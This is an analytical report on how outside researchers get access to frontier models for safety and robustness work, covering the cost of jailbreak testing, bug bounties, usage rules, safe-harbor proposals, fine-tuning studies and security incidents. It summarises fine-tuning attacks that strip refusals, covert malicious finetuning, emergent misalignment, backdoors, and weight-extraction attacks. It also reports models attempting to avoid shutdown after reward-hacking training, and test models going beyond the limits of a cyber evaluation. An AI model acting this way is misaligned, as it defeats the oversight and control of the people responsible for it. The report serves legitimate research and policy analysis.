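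Two of these companies have made small general offers. In late 2024 xAI gave every API user $25 a month in credits during a public test. Mistral has a free plan that requires only a verified phone number, according to Mistral AI's *How can I try the API for free with the Experiment plan?* These offers are enough for a pilot study, but neither is a research program.

### What $1,000 buys

Prices differ between models and change often. Suppose that a model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The cost of an experiment in dollars is then

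(4 × input tokens + 20 × output tokens) / 1,000,000

A jailbreak attempt with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.4 cents, so $1,000 buys about 71,000 attempts. Other experiments use up the money much faster.

| Experiment | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Number for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1,000 | 500 | $0.014 | 71,000 |
| One attempt, with a second call to grade the reply | 3,000 | 550 | $0.023 | 43,000 |
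| One attempt on a model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning first | 1,000 | 5,500 | $0.114 | 8,800 |
| A conversation with ten such messages and replies | 77,500 | 5,000 | $0.41 | 2,400 |
| One agent run | 200,000 | 20,000 | $1.20 | 830 |

The conversation costs far more than ten separate attempts because the model processes all the earlier text again before each reply, and the researcher pays for that text every time. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the difference. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, has the same problem on a larger scale.

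If she spent the whole grant on single attempts at one request and never got a harmful answer, the 3/p rule would let her rule out failure rates above about 1 in 24,000. With agent runs, she could rule out only rates above about 1 in 280. Credits therefore allow much less thorough testing of an agent than of a chatbot, even though a rare failure by an agent may do more damage.

Anthropic's results suggest that if our researcher did as well against the biology filter as its testers did against the older filter, the grant's 71,000 queries would give her roughly a 74% chance of finding one new, broadly effective jailbreak. A 95% chance would take 160,000 queries, which would cost about $2,240. These figures assume short, separate messages. If she used ten-message conversations, the grant would cover only about 24,000 replies, and her chance would fall to about 37%.

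A $1,000 grant is too small for large sampling studies. At 1.4 cents per reply, repeating Angell and colleagues' experiment would cost about $44,000 per model. The grant would pay for about 230 replies per request, too few to show that Llama-3.1-8B was less safe than Qwen2.5-7B.

The same companies have been more generous to scientists who use their models as tools. Anthropic's AI for Science program offered up to $20,000 in API credits, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). OpenAI offered 100,000 academics a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). A year of that subscription costs $2,400. Axios pointed out that the offer doesn't provide access to weights and training data, a central request from people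 who study AI itself.

### Fellowships and mentorship

Fellowships involve much more money per person than free API credits. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot program, runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. It accepted applications until May 3 and includes robustness among its priorities (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and regular mentorship from OpenAI staff, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. They can work remotely or in a shared workspace in Berkeley. OpenAI expects them to produce a substantial result by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

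The Anthropic Fellows Program is older and larger. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship, though several fellows may share one paper. Each fellowship lasts four months and includes about $15,000 a month for computing. The total is about $60,000, or 60 times the usual credit award. Anthropic does not require a PhD or previous publications, and applications for the January cohort close on October 18.

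One former fellow, whose project was close to our researcher's subject, developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes this work as a key part of the safeguards it later adopted. An outsider with $1,000 in credits could have run some of the same experiments, but would have had more trouble finding out what Anthropic needed or getting it to use the method.

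Unlike researchers who receive only API credits, fellows have mentors who can tell them which ideas the company has already tried and may notice early that an experiment is measuring the wrong thing.

Mentors also influence the choice of subject. At Anthropic, they pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. Researchers with credits pick their own questions, although the company still decides whether the subject deserves support. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company full-time. That is good for training safety researchers, but it means that some of the people studying the company's models may hope to work there.

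Company staff also mentor researchers through outside programs. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all provide mentors for MATS, an independent training program in AI safety research. In 2025 the institute counted only one OpenAI mentor. OpenAI also committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created.

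### Cost, depth and permission

Credits reduce the cost of experiments that a researcher with a larger budget could already run. The savings matter most to people with little institutional support, whom OpenAI particularly encourages to apply.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026), a study of African evaluation projects, describes one by Masakhane, an African research community. Masakhane had people translate two English benchmarks into six African languages, then tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on them. OpenAI provided free credits, and several of the project's co-authors worked there. The team designed the study and published it independently, but could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and the work would have stopped if the companies had ended the team's access. Because a company can withdraw its credits, Adan and colleagues count them as giving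 evaluators only partial control over their resources, whereas they treat a foundation grant as under the evaluators' control for as long as it lasts.

With 71,000 attempts, our researcher can try many more ideas against the biology filter, but she still needs deeper access to see the filter's scores or use a helpful-only model for comparison.

Credits don't give a researcher permission to attack a model's safety filter. Anthropic acts when the rate of violations in an organization's prompts passes a threshold, so an account used only for jailbreaks could lose access long before the credits ran out. A study of typos or rephrased questions needs many queries but breaks no rules, so it avoids that problem.

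## Permission to attack: usage rules, relaxed filters and bug bounties

To test a safeguard, a researcher has to send the kinds of requests that developers close accounts for. Developers enforce their rules unevenly, so the risk is hard to judge. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, though they withheld most details to protect the researchers. Midjourney had suspended the most, while OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found plagiarism in its image generator's output. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard once the company has banned the old credit card and email address.

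In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers and found evidence of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. With so little guidance, many researchers waited to see which methods others could use without being penalized, then kept to similar ones.

### Anthropic's rule and its two exceptions

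Anthropic does not exempt recipients of its free credits from its Usage Policy, and it counts violations across a whole organization. If a research group shares one account, one member's jailbreak study could therefore cause the whole group to lose access.

The first exception is for people who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee. The employee starts an internal approval process, and if it succeeds, Anthropic labels the account as exempt. Anthropic doesn't publish the criteria. The label presumably protects the account from enforcement but leaves the classifiers running, which would suit our researcher because she needs the biology filter on. She can't apply for the label herself, so without a contact at the company she has to use the second exception, the bug bounty.

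### Bug bounties

Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants get free access to a copy of the company's latest model with its current classifiers, along with a set of harmful biology questions. They may attack this copy as much as they like, provided they use it only for authorized testing. Anthropic pays for new universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed answers to the questions. It grades the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale.

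OpenAI has defined success more strictly. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required participants to find a single prompt that would get answers to all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The full reward was for the first person to do so, and partial success could earn a smaller award. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward.

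| Bounty | What participants attack | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | A safety system it had not yet released | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | The classifiers on its latest model | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | $50,000 |

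Anthropic opened its 2024 program to attacks in several high-risk domains, while the 2026 programs at both companies cover only biology. Rewards have risen, perhaps because jailbreaks have become harder to find or because the companies now have more to lose from them.

A bounty gives our researcher permission to attack and free queries, but her earnings are less certain. If Anthropic's testers had found a full jailbreak at the end of their 1,700 hours on its final filter, a single top reward of $35,000 would have come to about $21 an hour.

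A bounty also pays for a narrower result than most robustness studies aim for. A researcher might want to know why a filter fails more often in some languages, or whether a whole class of attacks has stopped working. Neither answer would earn a reward without a universal jailbreak. She could still collect the data, but she would have trouble publishing it.

Anthropic requires participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. They may say that the program exists and that they took part, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or details of the classifiers, models or test questions. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

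Because of these terms, outsiders learn the results mainly from the companies. OpenAI raised its reward in July without saying whether anyone had won the earlier one, so the public can't tell whether GPT-5.5's safeguards held or the company fixed them after a successful attack. Confidentiality has a safety benefit, since publishing a working biology jailbreak is dangerous. The case for secrecy is weaker once the company has fixed the vulnerability, unless similar attacks still work.

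### Verified-user programs

Developers have also set up programs that check who a user is and then relax some filters for ordinary work, such as a security engineer's malware analysis or a virologist's research.

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organizations. In April it added more tiers. Users in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse security work less often. Some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models sometimes refused legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Trusted users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies.

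OpenAI's program for biology, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, is harder to enter. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. They apply through their account representative, which a university researcher with $1,000 in credits is unlikely to have. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do. Approved users get more detailed answers on subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization.

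Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming reported flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests and writing attack code | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

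An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A decision on Red Team Access takes at least two weeks and requires more evidence, such as professional certifications or a record of published flaws, as well as background checks on staff. Anthropic and the US government review every application for Specialized Access together.

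Even in the highest tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and extortion, among other activities. It normally retains all participants' data to monitor for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access. It may also turn down an organization because of the country it works in or because its customers are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies.

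None of these programs lists testing the developer's own safeguards among its purposes. The approved uses of OpenAI's cyber program include ordinary security tasks such as education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The name "Red Team Access" is misleading for a robustness researcher, since these teams attack computer networks, using the model as one of their tools.

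Our researcher would gain little from Anthropic's program because it changes only the cyber safeguards and leaves the biology filter on in every tier. A colleague who studies the cyber filter could collect less-filtered answers for comparison if she qualified through her ordinary security work. She would still need separate permission to attack the standard filter.

### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of strict filters

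Complaints about filters grew in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its cyber and biology filters passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model would give deliberately weaker answers to requests for help with building frontier language models, without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

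After a day of protest from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologized and said it would make these limits visible. Safety researchers had a particular reason to object, because much of their work involves training models and looks like frontier development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) describes asking many friends in the field, almost none of whom could tell whether their projects would trigger the limits. Hidden limits would also spoil experiments, because a researcher who got a weak answer couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had reduced it.

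The same essay gives a reason for hiding them. The UK AI Security Institute had published an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers using only whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. Hiding the flag would deprive an attacker of that information, but it would also hinder robustness research, because our researcher needs the same information to find out which safeguard stopped her. With Fable 5's visible filters, she at least knows when a classifier has fired.

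Visible filters also caused trouble because Anthropic had deliberately made them strict. It blocks a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests to avoid missing harmful ones, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It also expected to block penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work until it had better ways to identify legitimate users. In biology, it accepted many wrongly blocked requests because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

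The filters had a large effect on outside measurements. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but only 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures, so the filters must have stopped well over a third of the questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the completion rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% for those its safeguards passed to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall score is a simple average over all tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. The reduced scores fairly measure what customers get, but they underestimate what someone who evaded the filters could do.

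Safety researchers outside the companies described similar problems in replies to *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from summer 2026. The essay predicted that safeguards would add little to the gap between insiders and outsiders, partly because its writer had seen no complaints from safety researchers. One reply came from someone who works on AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of models that might be trying to cause harm. They said cyber filters had been "a huge issue" for their research, including on Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5's filters interfered with more of it. A researcher at Forethought, which studies long-term strategy for AI, said they were blocked "reasonably often" during about five days of using Fable 5 to review documents and think through arguments.

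Others in the discussion worried about evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, did not have a version of Fable 5 without the strict filters on AI research. A METR employee thought constant filtering would seriously harm METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research. These are individual accounts, mostly from people with a reason to complain, and they don't show how often the filters disrupted safety work overall.

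METR avoided this problem with at least one OpenAI model. According to one reply, METR had stated publicly that OpenAI gave it "railfree" access (access without the usual safeguards) to GPT-5.6 Sol for an evaluation before release. METR therefore did not have to consider whether a filter had caused a poor result. Another participant cautioned that permission to study a model in this way may not include permission to use it for other research. No one in the discussion identified a program through which outsiders could apply to have the filters on AI research relaxed, although such programs existed for cybersecurity.

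### A safe harbor for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed replacing case-by-case permission with a general "safe harbor" for good-faith research, a promise with a legal part and a technical part.

In the legal part, the developer promises not to sue researchers who follow published rules. Without this promise, researchers might be sued under two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorized access to a computer, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear how either law applies to a jailbreak, but OpenAI had already argued, in its copyright dispute with the New York Times, that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. A company's promise would not prevent criminal prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues asked governments to protect researchers from it separately.

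The technical part protects researchers' accounts. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, offer an open appeals process, and restore accounts suspended by mistake. It would also give up the right to reject research because the findings might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the rules, avoid harming other users, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law. That is far less restrictive than the bounties' nondisclosure agreements.

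Longpre and colleagues argue that people planning real harm could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers, because a court or reviewer would later judge them by what they did. Anyone who broke the rules or the law, or used a dangerous answer, would have no protection and could face the same penalties as before.

This reply works well for lawsuits, where there is time to examine the evidence. It works less well for account suspensions, which stop attacks in progress, because an appeal decided months later can't undo the release of an answer about a biological weapon. At the rate Anthropic's testers found broadly effective jailbreaks against its older filter, an attacker cut off after 2,000 queries would have about a 4% chance of finding one, compared with 95% for an attacker who could send 160,000.

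Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are hard to tell from attackers, and suggest that universities, nonprofits or public bodies could vet researchers in advance. Each organization would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on social media data. A developer could still choose only a few friendly partners, but this seems the most practical arrangement for dangerous subjects, since it leaves the filter on and gives the developer someone to hold responsible. The cyber programs also show that a company can check identities quickly.

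In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report compared a safe harbor to the protection that outside security testers already have, and argued that it would help build evidence about AI risks.

### Reporting flaws

A researcher who finds a jailbreak also has to decide whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues found no shared understanding of when to warn a company before publishing, or whether to publish the prompts. Companies varied greatly in how likely they were to respond. Some researchers told only close contacts, so others could not check the result or fix the flaw.

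Anthropic now takes reports of cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 through HackerOne, the platform that also hosts its biology bounty. It has drafted a scale for grading them, from 0 for findings of no real concern to 4 for critical ones. The grade combines four factors:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
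- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new scores 0 overall, so the same finding can become less serious as ordinary tools improve. Publication can make it more serious, because a technique that anyone can look up gets the full score on the last factor, while one that took months to find or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential can get zero. This scoring makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it leaves out the benefit of letting other researchers check the finding and other developers learn from it.

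Amazon privately reported a way around Fable 5's cyber filter, and Anthropic quickly trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Other developers might have needed the report too, since attacks found on one model sometimes work on others. But a participant in Anthropic's biology bounty would need the company's consent before warning OpenAI about a similar weakness.

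### What developers have adopted

OpenAI adopted part of the 2024 safe harbor proposal after reading a draft. It extended its existing legal protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta offered legal protection only for conventional security research, and each kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

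The technical part of the proposal has made less progress. Anthropic's 2026 terms for free credits contradict it by keeping normal enforcement in place for jailbreak research. The company can also reject an application for any reason, without explanation, whereas the proposal called for independent and transparent review. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties authorize testing, but only by people the companies accept, on subjects the companies choose, and without a right to publish after 90 days. It is unclear whether Google, Meta or Midjourney has moved closer to the proposal since 2024.

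## Fine-tuning and access to model internals

A researcher with permission and a budget can attack a model from outside, but she still can't change it or see what it computes. In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers retrain some of its chat models, often for a few dollars, and researchers soon used the service to show how easily retraining removes safety training. OpenAI is now closing the service. Outsiders have had far less opportunity to look inside closed models, and developers have some good reasons for restricting that access.

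### How a fine-tuning API works

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer of the company's fine-tuning API writes and uploads a file of example prompts, each with the reply she wants, then picks a base model and starts a training job. She can change a few settings, such as the number of passes through the file. The job runs on OpenAI's machines for minutes or hours and adjusts the model's weights so that its replies resemble her examples. She then receives a name for the altered model and can send it requests through the ordinary API, but she can't download it.

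OpenAI requires at least ten examples in a fine-tuning file and recommends starting with 50. Most customers fine-tune a model to get a certain style or format. But fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that OpenAI's safety training adjusted, so a customer can weaken the model's refusals, sometimes without meaning to.

OpenAI screens for this before and after training. Its *Vision fine-tuning* guide says the company first scans images and drops any that show people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs. Once the job finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. If too many replies in one category fail, it blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes similar checks on the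 training data and the model's outputs.

If a robustness researcher wants to measure how far fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, OpenAI's screening will block the model whose refusals she removed most successfully. She learns which categories the model failed but can't test it any further.

### What the fine-tuning studies found

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, were among the first to use the service this way. They needed no special access, because OpenAI had just opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, gave them to the model before and after training, and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of replies with the worst possible grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20.

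Training the model on an ordinary public dataset, which contained nothing designed to weaken its safeguards, also raised the share of harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8%. A business that only wanted a more helpful assistant could have made its model less safe by accident. GPT-4 graded the replies, but its grading would have to be very poor to account for changes this large.

GPT-4 was not yet open to general fine-tuning, so Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) needed an invitation. For *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, they worked with OpenAI as part of a red-teaming effort. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples, which a weaker model had helped to write, and got it to comply with harmful requests 95% of the time. The altered model remained about as useful on ordinary tasks. OpenAI added filters after the researchers reported the problem. Invited access worked well here because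 the company learned of the weakness before most customers could exploit it.

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reported an attack on GPT-4 that got past inspection of the training data, safety tests of the finished model and classifiers on its inputs and outputs. The altered model followed harmful instructions 99% of the time. Such screening still stops careless and unskilled attackers, but a developer can't rely on it to make fine-tuning safe to offer to any paying customer.

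These studies all asked whether training could remove refusals. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported a stranger result, that training a model to write insecure code could make it misaligned on unrelated questions. The researchers used OpenAI's public API to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. On eight questions they had selected, none of them about code, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

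In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a security class. The model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent bad intent behind the code as well as from the code itself. The team also trained a version with a backdoor, which misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt.

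Betley and colleagues could try their idea without first convincing anyone at OpenAI that it was promising. They needed only a commercially available model and a dataset that passed automated screening. An application process would have suited this project badly, because the team could hardly have promised a result that nobody expected.

Follow-up studies used different kinds of access. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) again relied partly on OpenAI's API. The team trained GPT-4.1 and other models on more than a thousand harmless examples of gaming a scoring rule, such as stuffing an essay with the words a grader looks for. GPT-4.1 then showed unrelated misbehaviour, including attempts to avoid being shut down.

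Outsiders discovered the problem in GPT-4o, but only OpenAI could look for the cause there, because that required access to the model's activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI staff found a pattern inside GPT-4o that they linked to a "toxic persona" and that largely controlled the effect. They also restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Outsiders who wanted to study the mechanism turned to smaller models with downloadable weights.

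### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organizations that had never used it on May 7, 2026, and to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. The published timeline does not include a reason for the closure.

The choice of models was already narrow. At the time of the announcement, customers could train only versions of GPT-4.1 on examples, according to a user in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. They could also train o4-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts. OpenAI's guide to image training still listed GPT-4o.

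Other routes remain, though most are narrow.

| Where | Newest closed models on offer | Who can use them | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | Training data and finished model |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement fine-tuning | Approved customers | Training data and outputs, under its earlier published rules |
| Google Cloud | Probably Gemini 3.5 Flash | Cloud customers | Unclear |
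| Amazon Bedrock | A preview of Claude fine-tuning | Unclear | Unclear |

Microsoft announced in May 2026 that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had left preview, but the company still limits who can use it. A researcher with access could not simply repeat the earlier studies, because she would have to design a grader instead of supplying a file of example answers. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 in December.

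Google's offer looks the most open. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a process much like OpenAI's. The list of models that can be fine-tuned comes from a weaker source, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). Despite its headline, the article lists 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and the older 2.5 series, but not 3.5 Pro. A researcher who wants to fine-tune Claude still has to go through Amazon.

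The closure will also make past results harder to check. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every fine-tuned version of them, on January 14, 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat Betley and colleagues' main experiment through OpenAI. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until March 31, 2027, but only for customers who had begun fine-tuning by the end of March 2026.

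### Opening internals without handing over the weights

A developer could let researchers study activations or gradients while keeping the weights on its own machines, in roughly three ways.

The simplest is an API that returns internal values along with the text. It has a practical drawback, because these values take up a great deal of space. Suppose that a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 activations per token, and that each activation takes two bytes. That comes to

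100 × 10,000 × 2 = 2,000,000 bytes

or two megabytes per token. One jailbreak attempt of 1,500 tokens would produce three gigabytes. If the model had 500 billion weights of two bytes each, about 330 attempts would send out as much data as the model itself contains. Downloads of that size would work against Anthropic's limits on data leaving its network.

A better design follows Shevlane's suggestion that the developer run the researcher's program and send back the results, which could be as small as one number per prompt. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, already works much like this, but it hosts models whose weights are public. On a closed model, someone would have to check that each program's output didn't leak the weights. Checking takes staff time, and the developer learns exactly what the researcher is looking for. Our researcher could easily specify in advance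 a program that records the biology filter's score for each attempt, but a search for an unknown backdoor involves many small experiments, each depending on the last, and would be painfully slow if each needed approval.

Secure enclaves could reduce the need for trust on both sides. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in a confidential test, and only the result they agreed to release comes out. In a 2024 pilot, the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Claude. The procedure worked, but the pilot did not test it on a model many thousands of times larger.

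Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. They think enclaves and related tools need to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. One related tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which could let a developer prove mathematically that it ran a test correctly without revealing the model.

The third way is to bring the researcher to the model. Banks and drug companies have long let inspectors read sensitive material in supervised rooms, on temporary accounts and company devices. In AI, METR has shown that something similar is feasible. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and a joint team from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both projects found new weaknesses, but neither dealt with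 activations or gradients.

The nearest thing to outside study of a closed model's internals is the work of Goodfire, an interpretability company, at OpenAI. There are no good public figures for what any of these methods would cost on a leading model. The main expense would probably be staff, since the model's developer would have to build the interface, review requests and supervise visitors.

### What worries developers

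*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gave developers a concrete reason to be careful with even small extras. At its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a large table of weights, W, to get a score for every token it might write next:

scores = W × h

The list might hold a few thousand numbers, while there are tens of thousands of tokens or more. The scores therefore can't all vary independently, and the pattern in them reveals the list's length. That length, called the hidden dimension, is a clue to the model's size, which developers often keep secret.

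"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the entire final weight matrix of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, showing that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. It also recovered the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting that model's full matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

The final table is only a small part of a model, and nobody could run GPT-3.5 Turbo with it alone. The team also used the ordinary API, so a company that had refused every researcher but left its API unchanged would have been just as exposed. The study is good evidence for withholding detailed scores from anonymous customers, but much weaker evidence for withholding them from a vetted researcher whose requests the developer records. A broad restriction would also hinder research, because log-probabilities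 make it practical to measure rare failures.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) collect examples of other ways developers have lost secrets in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the company's AI computing systems. OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to train its own models on answers from OpenAI's models. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

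The first two cases did not involve outside evaluators. The LLaMA case involved researchers, but Meta had given them the weights, which structured access avoids. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples aren't necessarily about evaluation and that some of the threats are hypothetical.

Other worries are harder to document. A researcher who can fine-tune a model and query its classifiers learns which attacks work, and that knowledge would be dangerous if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

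### Two incidents at METR

An evaluator's own security can also fail. Someone stole one of METR's API keys within weeks of METR publishing an account of its security in February. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists serious defences, including phishing-resistant logins, approved devices, automated searches for signs of a break-in, and rules that let only the people testing an unreleased model see its output.

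METR (2026) later reported that in March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An app on the server, written largely by an AI, had a fault that silently turned off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app, asked an agent for the API key and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000, roughly 600 times the usual award to an academic.

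METR didn't notice partly because the credits were free, so it got no alarming bill and couldn't set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were also used to odd error messages, because its own evaluations use so much compute.

In May, attackers made heavy use of AI agents to probe METR's public systems for weaknesses. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for searching its database of transcripts. A bug in the tool gave access to unpublished results, and some output from sensitive models had been stored there by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or reached any private data.

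This is METR's own account, which it showed to several AI companies before publication, though an outside security firm confirmed its findings on the March theft. The internal barriers worked in March, when the stolen key gave access only to public models. They failed in May because sensitive material had ended up outside them. METR was fortunate that the first person to find the bug was honest. Since then, METR has hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

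No weights or activations were at risk in either case. If METR had been storing activations from an unreleased model on its own servers, the May mistake could have exposed those too. That risk is a good reason to keep such material on the developer's machines, but a weaker reason to stop evaluators from studying it at all.

Evaluators also have to contain the models they test. In August 2026 OpenAI reported incidents at two outside testing partners in which a model went beyond the intended limits of a cyber evaluation. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, described an incident of this general kind in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It had no evidence that the incident had led to a breach of customer systems or a leak of customer data. It called for urgent discussion of when a model under test should have internet access.

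### Which objections the proposed controls answer

The RUSI paper pairs each kind of risk with controls. It draws on three workshops in late 2025 and contributions from 39 experts, some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Its risk ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and ordinary queries and evaluation results as the least risky. By these ratings, OpenAI sold the public a limited form of the riskiest access for years, while almost no outsider could get permission just to read activations.

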